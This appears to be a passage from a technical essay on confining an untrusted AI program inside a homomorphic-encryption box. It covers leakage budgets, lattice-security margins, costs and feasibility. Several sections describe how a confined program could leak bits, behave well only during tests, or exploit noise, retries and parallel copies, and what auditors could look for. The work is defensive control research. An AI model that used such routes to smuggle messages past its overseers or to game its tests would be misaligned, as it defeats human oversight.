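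3. *Computation.* Each evaluator runs the interpreter for the same number of steps and logs a fingerprint of the memory after each one. Anyone with copies of the ciphertexts can repeat a step and compare.
4. *Checker and format.* The last part of the circuit produces two encrypted bits, the checker's verdict and the answer. The circuit sets the answer to 0 if the verdict is 0, which leaves three possible combinations. The log covers this part like any other.
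5. *Admission.* A separate machine compares the three evaluators' results and passes one on only if all are identical. It signs a record with all three fingerprints, so an outsider can confirm that they match.
6. *Counting.* The device raises a hardware counter by one and signs the new count before it uses the key. The counter never returns to zero, so key 1 is valid for counts 1 to 20, key 2 for 21 to 40, and so on.
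7. *Release.* The device decrypts and rounds the two bits, then publishes the answer at noon with the count and the ciphertext's fingerprint.
8. *Erasure.* After 20 releases, the device erases the key and signs a record of this. Outsiders have to trust the hardware here too.

If the device decrypts the fourth combination, a verdict of 0 with an answer of 1, it must publish "no answer". An honest computation can't produce this combination, but an intruder's ciphertext could, and publishing it as a fourth visible outcome would raise the transcript from 1.58 to 2 bits per round.

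If the evaluators disagree, the device publishes "no answer" at noon and still raises the counter, so the count always equals the number of published answers. The comparison doesn't use the secret key, so the log can show openly which evaluator differed. The logs must never include measured noise, because an observer could turn it into equations about the key.

The protocol leaves out flooding because the scheme is exact. It also leaves out sanitization because only the device sees the value before rounding.

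### What the numbers guarantee

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of any wrong decryption | 1,000 × 2⁻¹²⁸ | about 2⁻¹¹⁸ |
| Security against finding any of the 50 keys, if all decryptions are correct | 128 − log₂ 50 | 122.4 bits |
| Transcript per key | 20 × log₂ 3 | 31.7 bits |
| Security of one key, by counting alone | 128 − 31.7 | 96.3 bits |
| Security against finding any of the 50 keys, by counting alone | 96.3 − log₂ 50 | 90.7 bits |
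| Message over the whole run | 1,000 × log₂ 3 | 1,585 bits |

The main protection is that decryption is very rarely wrong, because correct answers don't help anyone find a key. The 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of a wrong decryption per release must account for every bootstrapping used to produce that release.

The counting bound is a fallback in case the noise analysis is wrong or an intruder gets a forbidden ciphertext decrypted. It covers only the recovery of a complete key, and it leaves a fairly thin margin for a long-lived secret. A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would take about 64 years to do 2^90.7 operations, and several such machines would take less time.

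The calculation allows for 50 keys because every series starts with the same program, so finding one key can expose the other series too.

Changing keys doesn't shorten the message the program can send, which is 1,585 bits over the whole run, enough for 198 characters of text. The total can pass 256 bits, the amount that worried Terrisse, in round 162. Restarting the program makes a long message harder to send, unless the questions reveal which round it is.

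### When one assumption fails

If the builders estimate the noise on average inputs, the 2⁻¹¹⁸ figure fails, because the program may find data that makes the errors add up. The counting bound of 90.7 bits still holds.

An auditor would find nothing wrong in the logs, because every ciphertext comes from an honest computation. A warning sign would be a noise calculation that uses standard deviations or assumes independent errors without proving that the program can't make them depend on one another. Test questions may also help. For example, the operators could ask once per key whether 1,001 has a prime factor below 10. Since 7 divides 1,001, the checker should never let "no" through, so a published "no" points to a faulty checker or a wrong decryption, even if the program was trying to mislead. If a tenth of all rounds went wrong at random, 50 such tests would miss the problem only 0.5% of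 the time. But a program that recognizes the tests can behave well during them, so a clean record proves little.

An unlogged retry weakens the counting bound. Operators who dislike a "no answer" might run the round again with device software that doesn't count retries. An observer at one of the evaluators can see the second run, so with one retry allowed, a round has five outcomes: yes, no, and a refusal followed by yes, no or another refusal. Twenty rounds then leak up to 46.4 bits, which leaves 75.9 bits of security across the 50 keys. With up to nine retries, each round has 21 outcomes, and only 34.5 bits remain. One retry raises the chance of a wrong decryption only from 2⁻¹¹⁸ to 2⁻¹¹⁷. An auditor should look for two computations for the same round in any evaluator's log, or an answer published after noon. If the device counts retries, the key reaches its limit before the twentieth answer.

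Sharing one key among parallel copies can use up the counting bound. Ten copies with separate counters can make 200 releases under one key, or 317 bits, and the bound guarantees nothing after the ninth round. The chance of a wrong decryption rises only to about 2⁻¹¹⁵, so the main protection still holds. Each copy's log looks normal on its own, so an auditor has to compare the logs and look for a repeated key serial number. Different evaluation keys don't prove that the secret keys differ, because the device can generate several evaluation keys from one secret key.

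The operators might also switch to an approximate scheme to save time. The error bound would no longer apply, since every result contains noise. If the device publishes unrounded results, one release can be enough to reveal the key. The counting bound doesn't help either, because 20 numbers of 64 bits each make a transcript of 1,280 bits. If the device rounds every result to one of the three permitted answers, the counting bound still holds, but the program can leak information about the noise through ties between two answers. An auditor would see that the circuit's fingerprint has changed and that the log no longer shows bootstrapping after each step. Other clues are answers such as 1.0003 and rounds that finish much sooner than before.

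### What each defence bounds

| Defence | What it bounds | Assumption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission control | Which ciphertexts the device decrypts | One honest evaluator, or sound proofs | Leaks through permitted results |
| Answer format | What the program can write per round | The circuit applies the format before decryption | False or harmful answers |
| Decryption budget | Security lost per key | One counter covers all copies and retries | Individual facts about the program's memory |
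| Worst-case noise bound | Chance of a wrong decryption in an exact scheme | The bound covers all data the program can choose | Forged ciphertexts and the message itself |
| Noise flooding | What an approximate result reveals through its noise | A true maximum for the noise and a fixed number of releases | Long computations with too much noise to hide |
| Sanitization | What the noise reveals to a key holder | Fresh random numbers unknown to the key holder | Wrong answers and the value before rounding |
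| Key changes | Releases per key | Unconnected keys, erased after use | The total message and ciphertexts already copied |

### Margins when lattice problems may be easier than expected

Both security figures start from 128, the estimated strength of the scheme against the best known attack. A better attack would lower both figures, and in 2026 AI models found several results that affect such estimates.

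The attack on the HAWK signature scheme, mentioned earlier, is the clearest warning. Anthropic says the attack halved HAWK's effective key size, although the scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The Hacker News reports that HAWK's team confirmed the attack. Cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. He thinks too few people have studied the problems behind public-key cryptography, including lattice problems, to rule out better attacks.

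On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four more papers on lattices, based on work by unreleased Claude models. The main result is a quantum algorithm for *structured lattices*, which are built from polynomials and make encryption much faster than unstructured ones. The company says the algorithm beats older methods only at key sizes far larger than those in use (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption*, 2026). The result lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices, and the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones.

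MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers found that the attack falls far short of breaking the current US standards. The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break the smallest version of ML-KEM, the standard based on Kyber, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026).

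The panel found that security against quantum computers grows much more slowly than expected as the polynomials get longer. This matters more for homomorphic encryption than for ML-KEM, which keeps its polynomials at 256 coefficients and uses more of them for higher security levels. BFV and CKKS typically use polynomials with thousands of coefficients, and builders often lengthen them to gain security or room for noise.

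CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, counts BFV and CKKS among the affected schemes. He considers GSW, a much slower scheme based on plain learning with errors, unaffected. This is his own reading, not the panel's. TFHE falls between the two because its ordinary ciphertexts use plain learning with errors but its evaluation key uses polynomials. Breaking the evaluation key would be enough to reveal the secret key.

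IT-Administrator also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and whose running time grows slightly more slowly than exponentially. Builders should watch these closely because an improved version would not need a large quantum computer.

In April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum attack that, according to *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024), would have broken essentially all lattice-based fully homomorphic schemes. Other researchers found an error in it about a week later. *Quantum Security & PQC* (2026) describes an August 2026 draft in which Daniel Simon claims an efficient quantum algorithm for a problem connected to learning with errors. The draft only sketches several of its main proofs and has not been peer-reviewed. Waiting for every such claim to be settled isn't a safe policy for a box, because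 an observer can store ciphertexts now and attack them later.

Builders can include this uncertainty in the choice of λ. Let f be the fraction of the security level that they expect to survive future attacks, L the transcript bits per key, K the number of keys and T the security they want to keep. They then need

f · λ − L − log₂ K ≥ T.

For this box, L is 31.7 and log₂ K is 5.6. With T = 80, f · λ must be at least 117.3. If no better attack appears, f is 1 and λ = 128 is enough. If an attack halves the security level, as happened to HAWK, λ must be at least 235, so the builders should choose 256. At λ = 128, such an attack would leave only 26.7 bits of security by counting. Using a new key for every round would raise this to just 52.4 bits, because the encryption would have only 64.

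The choice of f is a judgement, and one broken signature scheme is little evidence to base it on. Halving is still a sensible case to plan for, since it has happened to a serious candidate for standardization. Because of the November result, builders who want more quantum security should also prefer using more polynomials to using longer ones, and TFHE allows this.

No choice of λ protects against an attack that works efficiently at every size. The panel therefore recommends "hybrids that combine schemes based on different mathematical foundations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. For stored files, this can be as simple as encrypting twice. For a box, the evaluator would have to run one homomorphic scheme inside another, and the overheads would multiply, so two schemes that each slow a program by a factor of 1,000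 would together slow it by a factor of a million. The common schemes also all rely on lattices, so combining them would add little diversity. Buterin says that researchers "desperately need" other foundations for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). Secret sharing already provides another foundation, if the builders can find parties who won't collude.

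The panel also advises making schemes easy to replace, which would protect only the box's future rounds.

### Running costs

Bootstrapping speed determines how much this box can compute in a day, because the interpreter refreshes every memory cell at every step. At one bootstrapping per millisecond, a memory of 1,024 bits takes about a second per step, so the program runs for about 84,000 steps between releases. An ordinary processor can do that many simple operations in less than a millisecond. With one megabyte of memory, the program runs for only ten steps a day.

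A neural network doesn't need a general interpreter, because its layers form a fixed circuit and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, can enter as encrypted data. A small language model with 100 million weights still performs about 100 million multiplications for each word or word fragment. If each multiplication and the addition that follows take about 400 encrypted gates on 8-bit numbers, each word needs about 40 billion bootstrappings. At one per millisecond, that would take about 15 months. A thousand machines running at that speed could do it in 11 hours, and hardware that runs many bootstrappings at once would shorten the time further. These are rough estimates for a bit-by-bit design, not measurements of an optimized system.

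Schemes that pack thousands of numbers into one ciphertext can do much better. Still, *Meeting in the Middle* (Magri, Marsh and Gebheim, 2026) concludes that generic homomorphic encryption makes neural networks impractical to run. Even a modest transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs millions of operations that are extremely slow under encryption. The paper proposes designing the network and the encryption scheme together. Since the circuit is known in advance, its builders can plan every bootstrapping before the first run and arrange the data to avoid slow shifts. They can also replace functions that are hard to compute under encryption with simple polynomials.

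In a test of one such function, softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, the encrypted version had an error below 0.5% and ran faster than a simple unencrypted program. The comparison left out encryption, decryption and any bootstrapping the rest of the network would need, and the unencrypted program didn't use the processor's support for parallel arithmetic. The test shows that individual parts can be fast, but it is little evidence of how much computation a whole model would need.

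Some of these savings are unsafe for an untrusted program. Magri and colleagues assume that the values in a trained network stay within known ranges, and they suggest measuring where noise builds up fastest. Someone who trained the network to leak could choose weights that, on rare inputs, push values outside those ranges and make noise build up differently than measured. The builders would have to enforce the ranges in the circuit and replace the measurements with worst-case bounds, which would lose some of the speed gained.

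### Is such a box worth building?

Nobody appears to have built this kind of box for an AI system. The demonstration of secret sharing ran only the Game of Life.

The 2024 forum essay that judged the approach impractical because of its overhead also argues that better hardware won't solve the problem, because encryption increases both the amount of data and the number of operations on any chip. Under very optimistic assumptions, specialized chips might reduce the overhead to between 10 and 100 times, but unencrypted AI hardware would keep improving too. Companies that compete on computing costs would have little reason to accept even a tenfold increase.

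That argument is strongest for the essay's design, which encrypts training as well as use. Training takes vastly more computation than answering 1,000 questions, so encrypting only the finished program avoids most of the encrypted computation. But it offers no protection during training, when the program runs unencrypted and may have a chance to do harm.

The essay also discusses spreading control among several parties with multi-party computation, and estimates that this would multiply the computing needed by another 100 or more. That estimate assumes the parties run homomorphic encryption inside the multi-party computation, so it doesn't apply to the secret-sharing proposal, which uses no homomorphic encryption.

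Christiano later became sceptical of his idea. In a forum discussion about funding research on homomorphic encryption for AI safety, he wrote that even a tenfold overhead would probably be too much. He expected AI systems to cause serious trouble through ordinary, widespread use long before an AI confined this tightly could do anything transformative. He also thought that much cheaper measures could deal with hidden physical channels. Another participant suggested isolated test computers in shielded rooms, with one-way data links and a full reset after each test.

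An isolated computer of that kind can enforce the same answer format and the same limit of 1,585 bits with almost no loss of speed. Encryption adds protection against the people who run the computer or break into it, since they can't read the program's memory or smuggle out its rejected answers. Whether encryption is worth the overhead therefore depends on how much the builders distrust those people, and on whether there are short questions valuable enough to justify running a program they are afraid to run in the open. Christiano's objection mainly concerns the second condition, and faster encryption would not address it.

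The essay raises a political objection that would remain even if encryption added no overhead. Whoever controls the keys decides who benefits from a very powerful system, and that concentration of power might be as dangerous as the AI. Splitting the key among several countries or institutions would reduce this risk, but any holder whose consent is required could block a release.
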